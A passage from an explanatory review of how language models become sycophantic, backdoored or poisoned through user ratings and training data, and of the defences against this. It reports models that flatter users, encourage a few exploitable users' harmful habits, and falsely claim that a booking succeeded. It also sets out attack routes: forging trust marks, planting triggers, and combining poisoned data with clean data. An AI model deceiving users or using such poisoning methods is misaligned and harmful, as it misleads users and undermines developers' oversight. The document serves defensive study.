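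OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI gave a longer, more cautious account. The update had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI thinks the user ratings probably amplified the sycophancy, but it has not published a test that separates their effect from that of the other changes.

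The ratings also made the problem harder to notice. If people like flattery, a model that flatters them will do well in any test based on what they like. Before release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, and their ratings and usage compared well with those for the old model. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and launched the model because users had responded well.

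Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model agrees with probability *p*. RL with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β), up to a constant, where *r* is its reward. Let m₁ be the average of that factor over responses that agree with the user and m₀ the average over responses that correct them. In the ideal solution, the probability of agreeing changes by

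p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀].

Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If m₁ is twice m₀, a model that agreed 50 percent of the time rises to 67 percent, while one that agreed 1 percent of the time rises only to about 2 percent. Ordinary ratings have the most influence on questions where the model is already unsure, because the factor p(1 − p) is largest there. Hillel's attacker maximizes the same factor by asking for a random choice.

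The averages involve an exponential, so a few agreeable responses with very high rewards can make m₁ the larger average even if corrections score better on average. Shapira and colleagues attribute the difference in reward to raters who favor agreement. In their experiments, such differences were common, and optimizing the reward changed the model's behavior in every configuration they tried.

Meta's live test gives a cleaner measurement than the GPT-4o case, because Han and colleagues changed only the weight on the heart reward. They gave each version at least a million prompts from real users. At a weight of 0.3, users left 28 percent more hearts than with the baseline, but the model's average helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. Its responses became more cheerful and began to include goodbyes in the middle of conversations, because users often leave a heart on a farewell. The share of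 responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent. At a weight of 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7 percent and helpfulness fell by 4 percent.

The heart reward also sometimes penalized correct refusals, since people rarely reward a chatbot for turning them down. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched users' messages to chatbots for approval and found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Some users were praising a model for answering a request it should have refused. Training on this praise would have much the same effect as an attack, even if the users didn't intend to poison a future model.

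### Targeting a few exploitable users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed that a model can learn to reserve its worst behavior for a small group of users, which can be harder to see in an average than sycophancy toward everyone. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds of KTO on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a harmful habit to a chatbot acting as a therapist. A few were written to be easily led and to rate the chatbot highly when it encouraged the habit. Even when these were only 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their habit, while it gave the others sound advice.

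This behavior resembles a backdoor triggered by a type of user, and ratings from the 98 percent of users who reward good advice don't penalize it. The model trained with 2 percent exploitable users scored about the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues used language models as the users and made some of them unrealistically easy to exploit. The chatbots are also old, though larger models from the Gemma 2 family behaved similarly when all users were exploitable. The study is best read as early evidence that the incentive exists, and it doesn't measure how often a current model would act on it. It also shows that an attack and ordinary pressure from user ratings can need different remedies. An attacker gives many ratings about one thing, so a developer can look for unusual accounts, but that check could miss exploitable users because each may give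 only a single sincere rating.

### Errors that users catch and model judges miss

A developer could avoid these problems by having language models judge the answers and ignoring user ratings. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the best recent reason not to. The study used 500 difficult questions, mostly on mathematics and code. A model inserted four kinds of error into good answers, such as reversing a condition or swapping a name. Another model then revised each faulty answer with or without a simulated user's comment on what was wrong.

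Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6 percent of the errors with the comment and 86.3 percent without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9 percent with it and 42.7 percent without. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the cases where Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error only with the comment and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It chose the corrected one 54.6 percent of the time and otherwise preferred the one that still had the error or called a tie. On complaints from real conversations, it chose the corrected answer 34 percent of the time. A model that can't find an error alone is apparently also worse at recognizing the correction.

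Most of these comments explained the error, which a thumbs-down can't do. In the test closest to a thumbs-down, comments that said only that the answer was wrong raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points for Gemini and 10.3 for Qwen. Even these gains may overstate the value of a thumbs-down, because every answer in the test contained an error, whereas real users also object to correct answers. The results from real conversations are also less certain, because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic check on whether a revision had fixed the user's complaint.

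The study also revised answers on the spot instead of training on them, although Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect training to bring the same benefit. Evidence from training is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained models on answers rewritten to address users' complaints, which helped on a set of short questions but not on longer and more complex ones. Don-Yehiya's team thinks that faulty judging made such feedback look less useful than it is. One of Liu's results partly supports this. A reward model compared answers written using the complaint with answers written without it. It picked the former 19 percent of the time when its input left out the complaint and 48 percent when its input included it, which is still no better than a draw.

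Developers can also use ratings to evaluate a chatbot without training it on them. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the heart reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Han and colleagues suggest using this score to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks on facts and safety. A developer who relied on the score alone would repeat OpenAI's mistake. An attacker would have much less influence than if the chatbot were trained on ratings, because a few hundred ratings could affect which finished model is released but couldn't teach a model to make a particular claim.

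### Caps and track records

The simplest limit on raters is a cap per account, like the one Bursztein recommends for spam filters. Nobody has published a test of a cap against Hillel's attack, and an attacker could again get around it by using more accounts. A cap also would not reduce sycophancy, which comes from ratings spread across many honest users.

Theory also gives little reason to rely on caps alone. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) considers *k* raters who each judge the same number of examples. Even with equal quotas, a single rater who misreports their preferences can, in the worst case, make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, a rater who disagrees with the others exaggerates a preference about something nobody cares about, which gives that rater more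 influence over the things people do care about.

A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, which is 1 percent for 100 raters. They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median. If nine raters put a weight of 1 on some feature and the tenth rater claims 100, the average is 10.9 but the median is still 1.

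The median rule suits a small panel better than the public. Part of the bound on its error grows as k√(d/n), where *k* is the number of raters, *d* is the number of features that describe a response, and *n* is the number of ratings per person. Ignoring constants, the bound is informative only if *n* exceeds d·k². With 100 raters and 10 features, each person would have to give more than 100,000 ratings, while most chatbot users give only a few. The theory also assumes that the developer chooses the examples people rate, whereas Hillel's attacker writes the prompts.

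There is even less evidence for weighting raters by their track record. Hao and Duan (*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, 2024) adjust each rater's weight over time according to accuracy. They prove that the total loss compared with following the best rater grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while simple averaging loses a constant amount per round. They tested this only in simulation. A developer would also need correct answers to score raters against, and an attacker could build up a good record on easy questions before rating a false claim highly. Weighting also might not reduce the influence of users who sincerely prefer flattery, since they could have excellent records on questions of fact.

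### Removing some ratings, or adding a reward that users can't change

Another option is to exclude ratings on questions of fact or safety. The two relevant tests for safety are not very encouraging. Han and colleagues used a small safety classifier to filter the data for their heart reward model, but dropped the filter because it barely reduced the model's bias against refusals. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini remove conversations with harmful answers before each round of training. This often reduced the harm but sometimes changed its form. When the chatbot's attempts to book a ticket failed, the unfiltered model learned to say the booking had worked. The filtered model stopped doing this but learned to talk users out of the trip.

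None of these studies tested a filter for factual questions. Such a filter would probably stop the crudest attempts to insert a false claim, but it might miss requests for code, which are not obviously questions of fact or safety. Hillel's attack worked best on those requests. Ratings of tone could also affect honesty indirectly, since agreeing with people is one way to sound friendly.

The remaining option is to keep the ratings and add a separate reward for honesty, based on data that users can't write to. The GPT-4o case offers some support for this, since OpenAI blames the model's sycophancy on the weakening of a reward signal that had kept it in check. Meta used a separate safety reward, trained on experts' judgments, to offset the heart reward's bias against refusals, but safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

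One reason may be how Meta combined the rewards. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the heart reward scored answers to everyday requests and the safety reward scored answers to hostile ones. A flattering answer to an everyday request could therefore earn a high score without being scored for safety. Scoring every answer for honesty as well would address this, especially if a dishonest answer received no reward however much users liked it. OpenAI combined rewards this way for GPT-5 by multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores. To stop the premature goodbyes, Han and colleagues similarly suggest counting the heart reward only when an answer is also helpful, but they did not test this.

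Shapira and colleagues derive a more precise correction. They find the model closest to the result of ordinary training among those that are no more sycophantic than the model before training. The developer can train this model by subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with the user. To avoid penalizing agreement with users who are right, the developer has to know which beliefs are false.

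For most questions, that knowledge would come from a model judge. The judge can miss the errors that users are good at catching, and its training labels need protection from dishonest annotators. A developer could reduce the problem by treating a thumbs-down as a request for review. An expert would check the answer and write the label, so the user would choose which answer gets reviewed but not what the model learns from it. An attacker could still waste the experts' time with false complaints, and experts could read only a small sample of a large service's ratings.

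## Marking trusted examples so that the model can tell them apart

A developer who has experts check some of its training examples has good reason to trust those more than the rest, but the training objective treats all examples alike. The developer can mark the trusted examples, for instance with a secret phrase or the name of a source. The mark becomes part of the input, so the model can learn to behave differently when it is present. Backdoors work the same way, and one defense deliberately copies them.

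### A secret prompt for the provider's safety examples

A customer of a fine-tuning service can remove a model's refusals. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, cite earlier work that did this through OpenAI's service with ten examples for less than $0.20. The provider can add its own safety examples to the customer's data, but they contradict the customer's examples, so a small number has a limited effect.

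Wang and colleagues avoid the contradiction by giving the provider a backdoor:

1. The provider generates a secret prompt of 150 random tokens (word fragments) that the customer never sees.
2. It puts the secret in front of the system message in each of its safety examples and leaves the customer's examples unchanged.
3. It fine-tunes the model on both sets together.
4. Whenever someone uses the finished model, the provider's software puts the secret in front of the system message again.

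Write s for the system message, u for the user's message, a for the answer and k for the secret. The objective is ordinary SFT:

L = Σ_customer [ −log π(a | s, u) ] + Σ_provider [ −log π(a | k + s, u) ],

where k + s means the secret followed by the system message. The customer's examples teach the model to comply when k is absent, the provider's teach it to refuse when k is present, and a single model can fit both. Users only ever reach the model with k in place, so it should refuse.

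In the main experiment, the customer uploaded 100 harmful examples and the provider added 11 safety examples, one for each category of harm in the test. The attack success rate is the share of answers that lack a standard refusal phrase, so even the original models score above zero.

| Training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Harmful examples only | 94.9% | 75.6% |
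| With 11 plain safety examples | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| With 11 safety examples and the secret | 3.6% | 14.9% |

The secret prompt did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities. Its advantage over plain safety examples was smaller in a more realistic test, where the customer hid the 100 harmful examples among 1,000 ordinary ones. On a dialogue summary task, the attack succeeded 22.6 percent of the time against plain safety examples and 10.6 percent against marked ones. On a database query task, the figures were 14.6 and 6.9 percent.

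The secret accounts for only part of the protection. When Wang and colleagues left it off at inference, the attack on their protected Llama model succeeded 26.2 percent of the time, still far below 94.9 percent, so the marked refusals evidently carried over to unmarked questions. Adding the string to the model trained on plain safety examples barely changed the result, so the string does not protect a model by itself. The choice of safety examples also mattered, and the attack succeeded 20.7 percent of the time when a language model had generated them.

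Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Wang's method on a newer model. In a position paper, *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that developers should use poisoning techniques to make models safer, and give planted triggers that produce safe responses as one example. They don't test Wang's method.

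Wang's customer also used no trigger, and it is unclear how the defense would cope with one. Plain safety examples do badly here. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs* (2025), a backdoor kept a high success rate even though 10 percent of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful requests with refusals. To see what a secret might add, suppose the log-odds that the model complies with a harmful request are

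b + t − v,

where *t* counts only when the customer's trigger is present and *v* only when the provider's secret is. The customer's examples raise *t* and the provider's raise *v*, but no training example contains both, so nothing guarantees that *v* will be large enough to outweigh *t*. The provider could add refusals that contain the secret along with a variety of odd phrases, and hope that the lesson extends to the real trigger.

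### Why the prompt has to stay secret

Wang's secret mark makes the model safer, so a user who types it into a prompt gains nothing. But a customer who learned the mark before training could attach it to harmful examples, which would then directly contradict the provider's examples. Wang and colleagues chose random tokens partly because users could guess a meaningful phrase. They did not test an attacker who knows the mark.

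An attacker has almost no chance of guessing 150 random tokens, but the secret is in every prompt, and a model can leak its system message. In Chen, Li and colleagues' tests of prompt injection, attackers often extracted a password that the system message told the model to protect. A provider could limit the damage by generating a new secret for each training run, so that a customer who extracted the old one couldn't use it to poison the next model.

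### Labels that name a source

A secret known only to the provider can separate its own examples from everyone else's, but it doesn't show which outside sources are more reliable than others. To help the model distinguish among those, a developer could label each document with its source and hope that the model learns which sources to rely on.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) found that this can happen without a special training method. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. The first stage used questions and answers about the aliases, along with definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of six characters. Definitions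 with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.

The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the other. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The second stage gave it no incentive to treat the tags differently, so it must have learned to do so in the first. The differences, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues call "small but significant", appeared across 20 runs with fresh random tags and were larger when the questions asked directly whom an alias stood for. Among Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size.

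One possible mechanism involves gradients. Let g_d be the gradient of the loss on a definition and g_q the gradient on a related question. A small training step of size η on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

−η g_d · g_q,

so the definition helps more when the two gradients point the same way. Before the second stage, the gradients were indeed better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag. The first stage had, in effect, taught the model something like the weight per source that a developer could have written into the loss. Why the gradients align is less clear. The effect faded as the researchers increased the batch size, but so did the model's accuracy in general. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers another explanation, in which the model infers a source's reliability because that would account for the rest of its training data.

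Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, got a much larger effect from sources that contradicted each other. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions without a source, which agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked the model what the remaining 20 chatbots did.

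| Share of unsourced descriptions that agree with TechNews | Answers that match TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model apparently picked the better source and followed it nearly all the time, even when that source was right only 75% of the time. The test only required the model to recall a description. Early experiments in which the model had to act on the description were inconclusive.

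### How an attacker could exploit a trusted label

In Berglund's experiment, the model learned to trust TechNews because its descriptions agreed with unlabeled text. An attacker who could write only unlabeled text might therefore try to weaken that trust by adding descriptions that contradict TechNews. The attacker would need one such description for every three honest ones to lower TechNews's reliability from 100 to 75 percent, and the table suggests that the model would still follow TechNews 92 percent of the time. This attack requires a lot of data, as does overriding a refusal without a trigger.

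Publishing false statements under a label that the model already trusts would take an attacker much less effort. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how reliably the tags predicted which definitions were correct. When the tags were right 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true definitions with the bad one, so the label outweighed the evidence in the questions and answers. A contributor could supply accurate data until the label was trusted and then add a few false examples, which would have more influence than they would without labels.

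Another result suggests that an attacker might not need a trusted label. On the direct questions, definitions with a new tag did better than those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they trained on everything in one stage. The model may have mainly learned to discount the bad source, in which case an attacker could publish under a new name.

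Models also respond to signs of credibility that no developer has added, such as the style of a research paper, which any attacker can imitate. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) gave models false information in the style of tweets, blogs, news reports and research papers. The more authoritative the style, the less accurate the models' answers became.

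### Newer models and labels

Nobody seems to have repeated the Krasheninnikov or Berglund experiment on a leading 2026 model, but newer studies test parts of the idea. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to accept as true whatever appears inside a special tag, so that they could test how models behave in situations that don't exist. Each training document came after a tagged statement and was written as if that statement were true.

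They then put new false statements in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without citing the tag as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent after training on 100 different statements and 86 percent after training on 10,000. When challenged, the trained model backed down more easily than models trained on one particular false fact. Even so, the experiment shows that a fairly recent model can learn a general meaning for a mark and apply it to content it has never seen. Anyone who could put text inside that tag could influence the model in the same way.

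Describing a source's reliability in words works less well. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen models multiple-choice questions and a prediction from a source of stated accuracy. With four options and a source that is right with probability *r*, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the predicted option by 3r/(1 − r), assuming the source's errors fall evenly on the other three. So a source with 25 percent accuracy should have no influence, and one with 0 percent accuracy should rule its prediction out. Both models moved substantially toward the prediction in both cases.

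That result concerns text in the prompt, but a model may also recognize a doubtful source during training and learn from it anyway. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a Llama model rated many synthetic documents as very likely to be machine-written, yet training on them changed its beliefs.

Labels in pretraining data can help for reasons unrelated to trust. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text and found that models learned more efficiently. Topic labels written by another model worked about as well, so the benefit may have come from grouping similar documents. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), the part of the address after the domain acted partly as a short summary of the page. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that models have difficulty discarding untrustworthy sources. It describes the models pretrained with such labels so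 far as small proofs of concept without modern post-training.

### When the model follows the mark and ignores the content

A model learns to trust a mark only if the mark is reliable, but if it is very reliable, the model can learn to depend on it instead of the skill it was meant to support. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. An annotation next to each option showed a high reward for the correct option and zero for the others. Every training answer was correct, so checking the answers would not have revealed a problem.

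At test time, Jia and Wu moved the high reward to a wrong option. Models trained with annotations chose that option on 97 to 100 percent of questions, compared with 12 to 16 percent for models trained without them. A nonsense word in place of "reward" had the same effect. The training had created an unintended backdoor that a forged mark could trigger. An ordinary test would not have revealed it, because the trained models still answered 72 to 78 percent of questions correctly on average when there was no annotation.

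The dependence was hard to remove or contain:

- Telling the models to ignore the annotation had almost no effect. Qwen3 still followed it on 97 percent of questions and Gemma on all of them.
- Qwen3 also followed labels it had not seen in training, such as star ratings and quality grades, on 80 to 98 percent of questions.
- DPO produced a similar dependence, though a weaker one.

Jia and Wu's annotation points to a particular answer, whereas a source label covers a whole document, so a forged source label would probably achieve less than their 97 to 100 percent. The closest evidence for source labels is Krasheninnikov's result at 95 percent reliability, where the tag also outweighed the truth.

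One suggested fix is to weaken the link between the annotation and the right answer. On another set of science questions, Qwen3 followed a misleading annotation only 5 percent of the time if the annotation had been right half the time in training, compared with 95 percent if it had always been right. But an annotation that is right half the time is useless as a sign of trust. A developer might look for a level of reliability at which the model uses the annotation but still checks the content. Berglund's model followed its preferred source 92 percent of the time when the source was 75 percent reliable, so the range of suitable levels may be narrow.

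### Marking the suspect examples instead

A developer can also mark the examples it distrusts. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer takes training examples of bad behavior and adds an instruction that asks for that behavior. The model can then learn to associate the behavior with the instruction and is less likely to show it without the instruction. This could be useful when a dataset teaches a valuable skill along with a bad habit.

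However, the habit doesn't disappear. Training on insecure code can cause harmful behavior on unrelated topics. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on such code with a system message that described the assistant as malicious, and the trained models rarely behaved badly without a system message. A similar message brought the behavior back fairly easily, and even one about writing *secure* code did so to some degree. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculation prompts, diluting the bad data with good data, and fine-tuning on good data afterwards could each make a model look safe in standard tests while it still misbehaved on prompts with features of the bad training data, and that the triggers were hard to predict.

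Clean data can even strengthen such a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) first shows this with lists of numbers. A copy of Qwen3-8B that was told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists in reply to prompts containing a certain name. The lists contained no German, and a second copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, written without the German instruction in reply to prompts that did not contain the name. The model trained on both sets answered in German 72 percent of the time when the name was present and never when it was absent.

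They then combined this with inoculation prompts. In the poisoned examples, a system message asked the assistant to game the test for a task, and the assistant did so instead of doing the task. The clean examples were honest answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary assistant message. Every training set had 970 examples. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, measured at each run's worst point under the inoculation prompt.

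| Training | Under the inoculation prompt | Under the assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% poisoned | 6.7% | About the same as the untrained model |
| 20% poisoned, 80% clean | 15.7% | 4.5% |

The untrained model's rate under the inoculation prompt was 4.3 percent. After training on the mixture, the rate was 9.5 percent under a prompt that only resembled the inoculation prompt. The experiments were small, with three runs per setting, but they show that a developer can test suspect data on its own, find almost nothing, and then create a backdoor by mixing it with good data.

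Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model can attribute the behavior to either. It tends to choose the task, which has nothing to do with later conversations. Clean examples of the same task rule that explanation out and leave the trigger. If there are n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the behavior that shows up in conversations with the trigger is

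L = 1 / [ 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) ],

where *q* measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, and *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists blaming the task and the trigger. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples, L is then 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. When the clean data was less similar, the effect was weaker. Math problems had no such effect in the inoculation experiment, and general instructions had a small one.

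Different marks for trusted and suspect data create this contrast. Clarke and colleagues therefore suggest removing or standardizing any source tags before mixing data, although they haven't tested this on real mixtures. In the German experiment, removing the names from all the examples eliminated the behavior, but that poison was too subtle to have much effect without a trigger. In another experiment of theirs, openly bad financial advice made a model misbehave on every prompt, and adding a trigger and general instruction data confined the misbehavior to prompts with the trigger. For poison like that, separate marks could reduce the harm as long as nobody can later put the suspect mark in a prompt.

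### Whether an attacker can corrupt trust in the mark

The central objection to all these schemes is that a model learns how to respond to a mark from training data, which the attacker may also be able to write to. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) used about 15,000 fine-tuning examples to teach models what high, medium and low credibility labels mean. Someone who could edit those examples could teach the opposite. Even without tampering, a false but relevant text could be labeled highly credible, because a program assigned the labels according to how well each text matched the question.

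Wang's results show that the objection isn't always fatal. The customer wrote 100 of the 111 training examples, but the mark still worked because none of the customer's examples contained it. An attacker who cannot add the mark has no direct way to outweigh the marked examples by writing more of their own.

But the attacker can still add an exception, as the backdoor against StruQ and SecAlign showed. It worked even though the mark was unforgeable and the examples teaching the model about the mark were clean, because the attacker had taught the model a separate behavior for a trigger that never appeared in those examples.

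When two marks conflict, a model may follow the one with the clearer meaning. Jia and Wu put an explicit "correct answer" tag on the right option and the high reward on a wrong one. Qwen3 followed the reward only 14 percent of the time, and Llama followed the correctness tag 97 percent of the time. A model might therefore follow a trust mark over some learned cues, but neither cue in this test came from an attacker trying to make the model follow it.

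### What would have to hold

Above all, the attacker must not be able to add the trusted mark to training examples. A secret can ensure this when one provider writes all the marked examples. It works poorly for public datasets with many contributors, because every contributor would have to know it. For those datasets, a program would have to assign the mark based on a reliable record of each example's origin, perhaps with cryptographic signatures. The marked examples also have to be trustworthy. If a trusted public dataset of safety examples contained a poisoned one, that example would get the mark too, which could increase its influence.

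The developer also needs to remove forged marks, both from untrusted training text and from the prompts that the finished model reads. Deleting exact copies is easy but may not be enough, because Qwen3 followed labels it had never seen in training, and an approximate inoculation prompt brought back part of the bad behavior. A mark that isn't text would be harder to imitate. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the inoculation prompt with an adapter, a small set of added weights, which a user can't type into a prompt. The paper also reports that its inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the unwanted behavior, perhaps because the model refused. Code outside the model can enforce authority over actions without a learned mark, but it can't decide whether an answer to a user's question is harmful.

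Finally, the examples that teach the mark's meaning must be clean, and the model must not learn an exception to it from the remaining data. This last condition is the hardest to meet, because developers mark trusted data when they can't vouch for the rest. A useful next experiment would repeat Wang's defense on a current model with a customer who plants a trigger, and measure how often the secret prompt still produces a refusal when the trigger is also present.

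## Teaching safety during pretraining instead

Even with a trust mark, a model's safety behavior still depends on a fairly small set of fine-tuning examples. Another proposal is to start teaching safe behavior during pretraining, in the hope that later fine-tuning will not easily remove it. But most pretraining text comes from the public web, where almost anyone can write.

### Rewriting harmful web pages

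In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built SafeLM, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web documents for risk from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite those scored 1 to 3 to explain what was harmful about their subjects. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They used documents scored 4 or 5 to create dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then created educational articles based on those dialogues.

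The team also inserted a special tag at random points in unsafe text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure can drop the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

Right after pretraining, the attack success rate was 44 percent for an ordinary model and 11 percent for the safety-pretrained one. Both rates fell to nearly zero after the same instruction and refusal training. The difference returned when the team fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no safety content. The table shows the attack success rate after this fine-tuning as the team added each kind of data.

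| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With educational articles added | 20.0% |
| With harmfulness tags added | About 8% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) also found that training only on safe text produced the least safe base models. With ordinary decoding, the safest base models were trained on safe text first, with the rewritten material added after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining, so a developer apparently doesn't need to teach refusals from the beginning.

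Although the developer controls the rewriting, the pages come from the public, so an attacker could publish a harmful page containing an instruction to the rewriting model, much as Huang's attacker did with jailbreaks, to try to get text of their choice into the educational articles. They could also copy the harmfulness tag into harmless pages on some subject, so that the search procedure steers away from that subject. Deleting existing copies of the tag before training would stop the second attack. Nobody appears to have tested either attack.

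### Describing AI systems that behave well

The web contains many stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether a model learns to behave like the AI systems in such text. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality data, a stage called midtraining.

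For one model, the researchers used a list of keywords to remove text about AI from the data. For two others, they kept that text and added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the data, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI always chose well in the documents for one model and always chose badly in those for the other.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developer's specification or to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. For the last column, a system message told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

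| Pretraining data | Covered scenarios | New scenarios | Covered scenarios after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good examples had a large effect that lasted through post-training. The bad examples had a small effect on the base model, and after post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training. Adding the good examples lowered scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

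These results suggest that an attacker would have trouble making a model generally worse by posting stories about bad AI. Adding about 5.5 billion tokens of such text led to an increase of 6 points, which post-training reversed.

This result also depends on when the model sees the bad examples. When the team added only 500 million tokens of them in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, the base model chose the bad action 74 percent of the time. After post-training and without a system message, it still did so 46 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the ordinary model. An attacker has a better chance of controlling this timing by publishing a dataset that developers use late in training than by posting on the web, where the attacker can't choose when a model trains on the post.

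The test measures only which of two written options a model picks, not what it would do as an agent or whether it would refuse a harmful request. The good documents also closely resemble the test questions. General fiction about friendly AI had much less effect when the team used it instead.

### What later fine-tuning can undo

An independent test confirms that SafeLM's refusals are unusually durable, but it also suggests that safety pretraining may reduce general ability. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety post-training to SafeLM and to SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model with the same architecture. SafeLM stayed much safer after fine-tuning on mathematics, but its average score on three tests of general ability was 27 percent, well below the ordinary model's. Maini's team, comparing models from their own training runs, had reported no loss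 on standard benchmarks. SmolLM2 comes from a separate training run, so the safety data may not explain the whole gap.

Shang and colleagues also found a way to pass on some of the durability without repeating pretraining. They had an ordinary model (the student) write responses to prompts from SafeLM's safety data, then trained it to bring its probability for each next token closer to that of SafeLM (the teacher). Later fine-tuning on mathematics raised the student's attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for a model that had only the usual safety post-training. The student's general ability score was 48 percent. A developer who uses this method depends on whoever trained the teacher and on the web pages in its pretraining data.

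Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 1.86 million harmless conversations about code and multiple-choice questions, and the good behavior lasted. But the models without special pretraining data also kept roughly the behavior they had after post-training. The test therefore doesn't show that behavior learned in pretraining is harder to remove than behavior learned later.

Safety pretraining may offer little protection against someone who deliberately fine-tunes a model to misbehave. When Tice and colleagues trained their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all of them, including the one pretrained on text about well-behaved AI, began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Safety pretraining still seems useful for a customer who wants a better mathematics model and might damage its refusals by accident.

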